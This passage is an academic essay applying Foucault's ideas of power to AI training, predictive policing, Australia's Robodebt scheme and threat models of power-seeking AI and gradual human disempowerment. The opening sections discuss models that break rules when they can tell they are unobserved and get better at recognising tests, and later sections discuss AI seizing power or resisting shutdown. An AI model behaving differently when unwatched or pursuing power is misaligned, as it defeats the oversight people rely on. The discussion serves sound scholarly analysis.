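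Training a language model differs from the panopticon if the model can tell when it is being watched. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from a violation, loses 10 if it is noticed, and has a 30% chance of being noticed. An agent that cannot tell when anyone is watching always complies, because it expects to lose 3 points for a gain of 2. An agent that can tell complies in the 30% of cases where it is observed and breaks the rule in the other 70%. Bentham put blinds on the tower to prevent this. Baum and colleagues say that AI agents can often tell when they are under observation. They cite an experiment in which training against covert misbehaviour improved a model's conduct but also made it better at recognising tests, so the improvement was hard to interpret.

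The best reply is that equal rewards do not determine what a model learns. A teacher can correct only the cheating she notices, yet some pupils learn to be honest even when she is out of the room. A model corrected in thousands of observed cases might likewise learn "do not disclose", which is simpler than "do not disclose when someone would notice". Baum and colleagues accept that such tendencies may influence what a model learns, and do not claim that every trained model complies only conditionally. But they answer that nobody can verify what a model has learned by observing its behaviour, and that rewards for success still favour conditional compliance.

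This answer does not affect the fourth step, but it makes the sixth depend on how often training rewards a model for breaking a rule unnoticed. Developers can reduce that pressure by also rewarding an honest report that a task is impossible. The second premise does not apply to training on examples of good answers, because such training does not penalize violations, though it too provides no evidence about unobserved conduct. Written principles do not settle the matter either, since training on scored behaviour also shapes how a model responds to them.

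Baum and colleagues recommend making it impossible for an agent to violate norms that no gain should override, for example by denying it access to a file. Rouvroy objected to systems that constrain people in much the same way, because they remove occasions for disobedience and dispute. Whether a model could lose anything this way depends on whether it can be a subject.

### Can a model be a subject?

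D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, criticizes work on alignment for treating AI as a tool and leaving all the responsibility to humans. He redescribes the task as forming an ethical subject in a disciplinary setting. Such a subject would not only absorb norms but also direct its own conduct, reflect on the norms and sometimes revise them in dispute with others. D'Amato found that ChatGPT and similar systems of the time lacked this ability, which he says requires embodied self-care, embodied intentionality (being directed at the world through a body), imagination and reflexivity.

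The proposal is attractive if developers have chosen bad norms, since a self-conducting system could object to them. But the system could also revise norms that protect people. If Baum and colleagues are right about evidence, its behaviour in tests could not show whether it would still follow those norms elsewhere.

In *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* (2026), Ayala claims that generative AI already resists. He extends Heidegger's analysis of tools that become unavailable for use by adding another kind of resistance, "oblique generativity", in which a system produces more than its user asked for and the surplus cannot be eliminated. Foucault restricted power relations to free subjects who can act in several ways. Ayala replies that excluding non-humans is itself an exercise of power, and compares it to speciesism, which the philosopher Peter Singer defined as a bias in favour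 of the interests of one's own species.

Singer's argument concerns the interests of animals, so the comparison works only if Ayala can show that a model has interests to disregard. Unexpected output does not show this. In the earlier example, the trained model still insults the other side 2% of the time because the program draws its answers at random from a distribution, which is no more resistance than an unlucky roll of a die.

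Refusing to be governed in a certain way requires enough of a relation to oneself to treat one's conduct as one's own and want it to be different. Nobody has shown that a language model has this. Fukui argues that a model trained on written principles cannot object to its constraints, because any objection would count as non-compliance. Training would then penalise objections, but the model could still make them. A written objection would still be weak evidence of a self-relation, since a model can imitate the many objections in human texts. Better evidence would be a consistent stance towards its own conduct in situations where neither its training nor its prompt had favoured one.

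## Power without a central agent

Foucault held that power can be exercised only over free people, but that no person or group has to be in charge of the whole. This makes his theory attractive to people who study automated systems, because dozens of people may work on a benefits model or a police forecast, and often none of them intended all of its effects.

### Intentional and nonsubjective

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault wrote that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because nobody exercises power without some aim. They are nonsubjective because the pattern they form need not result from anyone's decision. His argument runs roughly as follows:

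1. People who exercise power locally have aims, and they often state them quite openly.
2. Their tactics connect. One tactic prompts another, spreads to new places, or depends on conditions that people elsewhere have created.
3. Connected tactics can form a comprehensive strategy, with a logic and aims that an observer can make out.
4. Often nobody invented this strategy, and few people could have put it into words.
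5. Therefore power can have aims and effects that no person or group chose as a whole.

In discussing power, Foucault warned readers not to look for "the headquarters that presides over its rationality". In his view, neither the governing caste, nor the groups that control the state, nor those who make the most important economic decisions direct the whole network of power.

Foucault's example is the long campaign against masturbation in children. Doctors advised parents to keep watch, and parents, nurses, servants and teachers did. Worried families then asked doctors, priests and psychiatrists for help, which gave psychiatry a new field of work. Psychiatrists examining children eventually began to question the sexuality of the adults. Everyone involved had an understandable reason for acting. A historian can describe a strategy of bringing family life under medical supervision, although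 no ministry planned it.

Foucault added that strategies and tactics depend on each other. Governments that wanted to influence the birth rate could use families because families worked differently from other institutions; a father was not the king's representative at home. But Foucault also argued that watching over infants could not have kept working as it did without eventually becoming part of a larger strategy.

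The third premise is the weakest because a historian who knows how things turned out can find a strategy in almost any outcome. Foucault therefore needs a way to tell a real strategy from a pattern read into events.

### Taylor's demand for a mechanism

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor pressed a related objection in *Foucault on freedom and truth*, first published in 1984. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, notes that Taylor agreed with Foucault that people can exercise power without consciously intending to. Taylor also accepted that actions can have orderly results nobody planned, as when sellers who each want a good price bring supply into line with demand. But he argued that such order needs an explanation that leads back to what people were trying to do. He thought Foucault gave no such explanation and so left it a mystery how there could be a purpose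 that was nobody's.

This demand is reasonable, and researchers have met it in the case of predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known product, was based on the assumption that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Officers can discover crimes only where they have been sent, and the software uses their records of these crimes for its next forecast.

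### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of balls labelled A and B, for two districts. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. It adds another ball with the same label only if the officer discovers a crime.

Suppose, as in one of their examples, that the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. Let the urn start with ten balls of each kind. Most days change nothing, so the table shows one possible sequence of the days on which the officer discovers a crime:

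| Latest discovery | A balls | B balls | Chance that the next patrol goes to B | Chance that the next discovery is in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 10 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| In B | 10 | 11 | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| In B | 10 | 12 | 54.5% | 56.9% |
| In A | 11 | 12 | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| In B | 11 | 13 | 54.2% | 56.5% |

The urn reaches the correct share of 52.4% after a single discovery, but it does not stay there. The odds that the next discovery is in B are always 1.1 times the odds that the next patrol goes to B, so on average each discovery raises B's share slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols.

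Even if both districts had the same crime rate, the urn's long-run division of patrols would depend on luck in the early rounds. If the urn started with ten balls for each district, one district or the other would end up with more than 60% of the patrols in about 37% of cases.

With crime rates as close as 10% and 11%, though, the runaway is very slow. Ignoring random variation, B's share rises from 50% to 60% only after about 1,400 discoveries, or 37 years of work for one officer. The process is faster where crime is frequent and the districts differ more. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to simulate two districts with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. They started the urn with the districts' past incident counts and gradually removed old records. The first district should have had 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated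 days.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example with 10% and 11%, B's share settles at only 53.6%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the police are, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

The researchers also propose a correction that discards discoveries from a district in proportion to how often officers go there. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, and officers make 99 discoveries in B and 10 in A. The department keeps a tenth of the discoveries from B (about 9.9) and nine tenths of those from A (about 9), so B's share of the new records is again 52.4%.

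The urn model provides the kind of explanation Taylor asked for. The officer wants to record what he sees, the analyst wants a forecast that fits the records, and the commander wants patrols where the crime is. The records connect their actions, which together produce what looks like a policy of targeting one district.

The urn model of police patrols accounts for only part of what Foucault claimed about power. The urn's contents drift in one direction without an aim. To call this a strategy, one would have to show that the drift benefits somebody who helps to keep it going, such as a police chief who sees no reason to investigate it because his arrest figures are rising. The model also does not explain how psychiatry came to supervise families, which needs its own history. Power can also stop being nonsubjective. Once researchers have shown a police chief the feedback loop and a way to break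 it, he is choosing the result if he carries on as before.

### Freedom and states of domination

The people who live in district B can film the officers, complain to the council or stay indoors. Foucault thought that a power relation requires some room to respond in ways like these, which a slave in chains does not have. He set this requirement very low in a January 1984 interview, which *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) quotes at length. Even nearly total control over someone is still a power relation, as long as the person controlled can kill himself, jump out of the window or kill his master. Almost everyone is free by this test, so being free in this sense would not comfort a claimant.

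Foucault therefore distinguished in the interview between power relations in general and states of domination. People constantly try to influence one another's conduct, and in many relationships either side can gain the upper hand. In a state of domination, the relation is more or less fixed, and the weaker side can do little to change it. He placed techniques of government between the two, since people often use them to establish and maintain domination. Scoring systems are among these techniques. An office can use a fraud score to dominate claimants if it never answers their letters, but the relation can still change if they can successfully challenge the score.

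Freyenhagen points out that Foucault wavered over whether domination differs from other power relations in degree or in kind. He also finds in Foucault's work a distinction between states of domination and their effects, where people accept existing power relations as if nobody could change them. Most of the visa applicants who compared experiences on Reddit come close to this kind of acceptance.

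Taylor had also argued that Foucault's concept of power is incoherent, because exercising power means imposing something on someone, which makes sense only if one can imagine that person free of it. Patton replies that Taylor treats freedom as the absence of outside obstacles, while Foucault was interested in how power shapes what people are able to want and do. A woman brought up on a certain idea of feminine virtue may meet no obstacle, because she has learned not to want anything that would conflict with that idea. On Patton's reading of Foucault, she becomes freer as the range of people she could become grows. This answers the charge of incoherence but leaves open which ways of shaping people are wrong.

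### Fraser and Habermas: which power is acceptable?

In the 1980s, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that if every society has power relations, a critic needs some way to tell acceptable power from unacceptable power. Fraser admired Foucault's histories but could not find such a standard in them, or a reason why people should resist domination rather than submit to it. Habermas concluded that Foucault's choice of sides was arbitrary because he could not justify it.

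Freyenhagen answers them with the 1984 interview, where Foucault says that people should be able to play games of power "with a minimum of domination". This standard is negative, but people can apply it without agreeing on an ideal, just as doctors can relieve pain without agreeing on what perfect health is. Freyenhagen adds that the demand for a foundation rests on the assumption that people must justify a value philosophically before relying on it, which Foucault would have rejected.

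This answers the complaint that Foucault had no standard. It is less successful against the complaint that he cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable power, because the standard settles too few cases. Suppose a benefits office can either check 1,000 claimants and hear every appeal within a week, or check 500 and abolish appeals. The second plan would subject fewer people to more complete domination, and a standard of minimum domination does not determine which plan is better. An office that hears every appeal but pays too little to live on may not be dominating anyone in Foucault's sense, but Fraser could still ask what is wrong with it.

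### Does domination need an agent?

Philosophers in the republican tradition define freedom as non-domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree because the slave's choices depend on the master's goodwill. Foucault, by contrast, thought that power exists only while somebody exercises it. Pettit's remedy is to control the powerful through laws, courts and elections, so that they have to take account of the people they affect. For this reason he held that only an agent, such as a person, company or state, can dominate. A network can make domination easier, but it cannot itself dominate because it has no will to control.

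Suppose that all 200 landlords in a town refuse tenants who have ever faced an eviction case. Each has a reason, they have not agreed on anything, and none of them could keep a tenant out of housing alone. A woman with an old case on file is shut out almost as completely as if one person owned every flat. On Pettit's view, her situation can be unjust without being domination, and Foucault's talk of domination without a central agent confuses being under someone's control with being unlucky. But apart from knowing whom to petition if there were a single owner, she may see little difference between the two situations.

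His condition is still useful because applying it means looking for an agent who could change the situation. For example, Parliament could seal old eviction records. Even if no agent produced a pattern, an agent may well be able to end it, and can be at fault if it continues.

### Lazar and Mühlhoff

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, studies power that people exercise through what he calls algorithmic intermediaries. These are the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. They monitor the relations they carry and alter them in real time, whereas a telephone line only carries a conversation. Lazar distinguishes the means of power, such as a law or an algorithm, from its modality, such as nudging, coercing or pre-empting. He thinks computing has changed which means and modalities prevail,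 though it may not have created entirely new modalities.

Lazar also holds that, so far, a person's relation to a company or a bot is reducible to relations with the people who run the company or who design or deploy the bot. He accepts that generative AI may change this. Foucault could agree about the present, since he too thought that power relations hold between people, though he denied that any of these people must have chosen the overall arrangement of power.

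Unlike Foucault, Lazar sets out when such power is proper. People must use it for justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and have the authority to use it. This is much closer to what Fraser wanted. But the police department in the urn example might meet all three conditions. Matching patrols to crime is a defensible aim, the police have authority over patrols, and every step follows the rules. The problem builds up over many rounds, so a legitimate procedure would have to check where the patrols have gone over several years.

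The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues in *The Ethics of AI* (2025) for an ethics that starts from power relations and collective responsibility instead of the individual agent. He illustrates the reason with his work on what he calls predictive privacy. Suppose 5% of an app's users state that they suffer from depression. The company can train a model on their data and estimate which of the other 95% are depressed, although those users never mentioned it. An ethics that examines each user's consent separately will miss this problem, because every user who disclosed something consented and did nothing blameworthy, even though together they made it possible to expose everyone else.

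When responsibility is collective, there is a danger that no particular person will have to act. The manager who decides to train the model and sell its estimates is in a different position from the users who filled in a form. Even after recognising that a harm has many contributors, someone still has to work out what each of them could have prevented.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover about A$1.5 billion in overpaid benefits, according to SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*. Software compared what people had declared to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their tax records. The scheme used no learning model, and its central calculation, income averaging, was simple division.

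Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the result every fortnight. For example, suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A man works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. He then loses his job, correctly declares zero income, and receives A$500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights.

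- His income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.
- At A$1,000 a fortnight, the benefit would fall by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450, to A$50.
- The scheme therefore concludes that he received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850.

In fact he owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady income, but people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, and the average overstates their income in those fortnights.

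SBS reports that Centrelink pursued almost 500,000 people for unlawful debts under the Robodebt scheme. One of them, Nicole Hibberd-Smith, had gone on benefits after her husband died unexpectedly. She received a letter saying she owed A$3,000. She tried to reach a legal centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed the money to pay. The scheme wrongfully took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, an average of about A$1,800 each, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. The government stopped the scheme in 2019, the same year the Federal Court declared it unlawful. The government settled a class action for A$112 million, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

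### What the inquiries found

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (The Mandarin, *Government’s ‘anti-welfare’ robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice*) and made 57 recommendations. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why officials no longer thought the scheme needed a change in the law. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had probably known that the proposal was misleading and kept silent. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison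 and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

In a sealed section, the Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the matter and concluded that an investigation was in the public interest (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

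The NACC published the results on 11 March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to a Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC cleared the other four, who included Morrison, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they or others had made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. Those admissions suggest that the NACC underestimated in 2024 what an investigation would find.

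### Description or excuse?

Some of this fits Foucault's account well. Ministers wanted savings, officials wanted to deliver them, and staff followed the procedure. Many people who had no wish to take money unlawfully helped do so for four years, and no single person ran the scheme from beginning to end.

But specific people did devise the scheme. Officials wrote a proposal, a minister took it to Cabinet, and a committee approved it. Foucault wrote that the makers of local tactics are often "without hypocrisy", but the NACC found that two officials had intentionally misled others about the scheme.

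One way to test whether power is nonsubjective is to ask what would have changed if one person had acted differently. If the officer in the urn model resigns, his successor's discoveries feed the same loop. If Withnell had been straightforward with the officials drafting the submission in 2015, they could have warned the committee that averaging was legally doubtful, though nobody can be certain that they would have. Ministers would then have had to ask Parliament for a new law or drop the plan. A few people could probably have stopped the scheme at that point, whereas the urn model has no such point until somebody notices the loop.

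"No central agent" therefore describes how Robodebt continued better than how it started. Foucault's argument does not support using the phrase to excuse the people responsible. His first premise is that people have aims where they exercise power, so an official who misleads a colleague is still answerable for doing so, even if she did not choose everything that followed.

Blaming only Withnell and Wilson would be the opposite mistake. The findings against them concern one episode each, and the NACC did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. The Greens complained that the political and bureaucratic "architects" had escaped, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Under Pettit's theory, a government department is an agent, so one can hold it responsible for demanding money without legal authority even if no individual in it knew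 enough to be guilty of the whole scheme.

Power can also seem to have no agent simply because nobody has published who decided what. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A claimant who cannot find out that software calculated her debt is unlikely to find out which official decided to use it.

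## Can power without a central agent describe loss of human control to AI?

Australia eventually stopped Robodebt, but some researchers fear that advanced AI will leave people unable to stop a harmful system. They describe two ways this could happen. In one, an AI system seeks power and takes it from humans. In the other, humans lose influence even though no person or machine sets out to take it. This second account sounds much like Foucault's idea of power whose overall pattern nobody chose.

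### An AI system that seeks power

Money, information and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how researchers get from this observation to a catastrophe:

1. Power is useful for most goals, so capable agents tend to pursue it whatever else they want.
2. Developers cannot be very confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it.
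3. An agent with superhuman abilities that pursued power would put humanity at risk of catastrophe.
4. Therefore creating such agents is catastrophically risky.

The second premise rests partly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves and defends only the first premise, which other philosophers have attacked. He imagines an agent whose preferences come from a random draw that favours no outcome. If one door leads to outcome A and another lets the agent choose later between B and C, the agent will take the second door two times in three, because its favourite is equally likely to be any of the three outcomes. But if one door leads to A or B and the other to C or D, the theory predicts nothing. Tarsney concludes that the premise is partly true but often of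 little use for prediction. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since a door that leaves every outcome open is never worse than another, whatever the agent wants.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales argues that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it. The obvious argument that they would confuses two meanings of "power". *Power-over* is the ability to make others do things, and if one party has it illegitimately, another is dominated. *Power-to* is the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do her patients. The argument that AI will seek power is about power-to, so it does not show that humans must lose power.

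Bales distinguishes three losses people might suffer: domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over them; incapacitation, in which they can no longer build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences where civilisation is going. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them switching it off. It would have to be strong enough to control them, but not so strong that their labour was no use to it and their anger no threat. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Even within it, paying people might be cheaper and safer than forcing them. A system could also harm people without controlling them, by taking land or energy they need.

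Whether an AI system has reason to seize power depends largely on how broad its goals are. A program with one minute to advise on a single share purchase has little reason to take over a country, while one meant to make as much money as possible, forever, has more. Bales thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He mentions in his notes that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside because it needs its own paper.

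### Gradual disempowerment

Other researchers had taken up something close to it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves only in small steps and never makes a coordinated grab for power. They make six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems shape our future and broadly deliver what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
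2. Two things keep them in line, deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
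6. If they drift far enough, especially together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mainly on the protection people get from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. According to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work, they may have no other work to move to. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and young people will stop training for jobs they expect to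 disappear. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.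 The harm was small, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers strike for a year, it loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the tax and only 10% comes from wages, the same strike costs the government 1%, and it can ignore the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil and depend less on their citizens. A government must also keep its police and soldiers on its side, since they can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that replaced them might not refuse. Elections could go on as before while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them.

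Using one of these systems to correct another can worsen the problem in the second. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. The companies would meanwhile have more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A follow-up essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, compares the hope that these systems will correct one another to a shell game. Each answer is reasonable by itself, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states, but all these systems come to need people less at the same time.

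Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this loss of control. They propose measuring it by tracking, for example, AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building faster and more representative democratic procedures. Such rules cost money, so companies will want to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners' incentives are part of the problem.

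### Accumulative risk, and where Foucault is missing

Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under the decisive hypothesis, a sudden large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, lost jobs and the decay of trust build up and interact, weakening society until a modest shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

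Kasirzadeh's account connects people who worry about extinction with people who worry about discrimination or privacy, who often fail to engage with each other's arguments, because it treats today's harms as possible steps towards a catastrophe. In her account society eventually breaks down, whereas under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, society may run very smoothly but no longer need its people.

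Kulveit and colleagues do not mention or cite Foucault, although all this invites comparison with him. They cite the British sociologist Anthony Giddens on how people and social systems shape each other, and take their other ideas mainly from economics, theories of cultural evolution and the history of the state. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. Anyone who describes loss of control in Foucault's terms is therefore offering an interpretation and has to argue for it.

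### Critics of the disempowerment thesis

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for treating technology as a force with its own momentum and for including only feedback loops that make things worse. Real societies also contain feedback that slows a process down, because people notice it, interpret it and organise against it. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition, and he expects major conflict over AI before or during its spread. People will act on what they expect from AI, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. He calls the resulting upheaval a *social singularity*, and it might arrive before any machine powerful enough to justify it.

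This is a good objection to any claim that the process is inevitable. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest but argue that AI-assisted police could predict it and shut it down. The disagreement is about timing. Strikes and mutinies work while employers need workers and armies need soldiers. Jedlička's conflict could change the outcome if people become alarmed early, but if they become alarmed late, they will have little left to withhold. Conflict could also speed the process up, since a government that fears unrest has a reason to automate its police. Jedlička wants to widen the range of futures that people consider, and he does not say which is likely.

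Other criticism concerns vagueness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes gradual disempowerment seriously but says it still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing tasks to AI is not enough, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. This definition makes the thesis clearer but much harder to prove, because someone would have to show that no realistic means of regaining influence remained.

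The direct evidence is thin. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a shorter, peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Position*, at a leading machine-learning conference, but it reports no experiment. The 60% labour share also suggests that the economic part of the process was not yet well under way when they wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's use of chatbots. It suggests that humans working with AI assistants will compete with other humans before AI agents do. If the assistants distort what their users value, but these human-AI teams still win because they work faster, important work may gradually stop reflecting human values. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

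*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that attend to whatever causes the most outrage, lose the staff who could plan ahead, and delegate more to AI. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if institutions adopt the usual safeguards. But the equations assume these mechanisms, so the results cannot show that real governments behave this way or how fast they would lose capacity.

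### The case for a Foucauldian description

The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, likens autonomous AI to what Foucault called governmentality. On this reading of Foucault, states came to depend on techniques that did not originate with them and in which laws were one tactic among others. Veitch thinks AI is now affecting states in a similar way. He quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

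In his account, this happens in two stages. In the first, *venture legalism*, companies use the law and its loopholes to make quick profits. For example, they copy text and pictures from the internet to train models and maintain that this is lawful. Copyright holders disagree, but both sides accept that the question is a legal one. In the second stage, *algorithmic a-legality*, systems act on their own in ways that the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal, because the systems are not legal persons and sanctions do not affect them.

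Together with Kulveit and colleagues' account and Foucault's idea of nonsubjective power, this suggests the following argument:

1. Power can guide people by arranging what they are able to do, without commanding them.
2. Officials, companies and customers adopt AI for reasons of their own, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival.
3. Their choices connect, because each adoption makes it easier or more necessary for others to follow.
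4. Together they rearrange the economy, culture and the state so that what people do matters less to all three.
5. Nobody needs to have chosen this result as a whole.
6. Therefore gradual disempowerment is a case of nonsubjective power.

The argument has the same gap as the urn model of police patrols, because a drift that nobody chose is a strategy only if those who benefit from it help sustain it. Kulveit and colleagues do give examples of this, such as AI companies that resist regulation to protect their future profits, and some people attached to an AI companion who try to reduce the stigma against such relationships. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much of the drift these beneficiaries sustain.

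Veitch's own claim goes further than the argument needs. A bridge is not a legal person and punishment has no effect on it, but courts can still hold its builder responsible. The Dutch regulator likewise fined Uber for what its software had done to drivers. Veitch has a better case with software agents that manage their own money and run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls, because regulators may be unable to reach anyone to fine. The analogy with governmentality is also ambiguous. In the lecture Veitch quotes, Foucault said that taking up the new techniques had allowed the state to survive, so a ministry that uses a lot of AI may be changed rather than weakened.

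### The autonomous social machine

A *social machine* lies between a tool that an office uses and an AI system with plans of its own. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, use the term for a machine in which humans perform the functions of some parts. Examples include an assembly line and a bureaucracy such as a post office. A clerk who stamps a form need not know, and cannot decide, what the whole machine does.

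A designer can build such a machine from the top down, by giving each participant instructions, or from the bottom up, by letting people pursue their own ends in a setting where their combined actions produce something else. In the ESP game, two strangers see the same picture and score if they type the same word. They play for fun, and each matching word labels the image for a search engine. The game's inventors estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

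The machine becomes autonomous when it acts on goals of its own, here meaning only that the system as a whole adjusts its behaviour to raise some measured quantity. For a ride-hailing platform, that quantity might be completed trips. Drivers want money, passengers want to get home, and the software sets prices and uses ratings to keep the number of trips high. Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that what such a machine maximises may not be good for the people in it.

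This closely resembles power as Foucault describes it, with aims that no participant chose as a whole. It also meets Taylor's demand for a mechanism, because an engineer can point to the quantity and the feedback loop. The two accounts of losing control partly overlap here, since the platform has a goal, as a power-seeking system does, but pursues it through thousands of people who each have reasons to take part. The case differs from that of Foucault's family doctors because somebody typed in the goal and can usually change it.

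### Objections to the Foucauldian description

Foucault held that power acts only on people who can respond. At the end of gradual disempowerment, no response makes any difference, and Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm. His theory may therefore stop applying just when the outcome becomes serious. One can reply that Foucault counted even very limited responses. A citizen whose vote changes nothing but who can still refuse to fill in a form lives in what he called a state of domination, so his theory applies to most of the process. It does not cover AI systems above Bales's Goldilocks zone. These might flood a valley to cool their computers without trying to influence the people who live there, which Foucault would call capacity rather than power.

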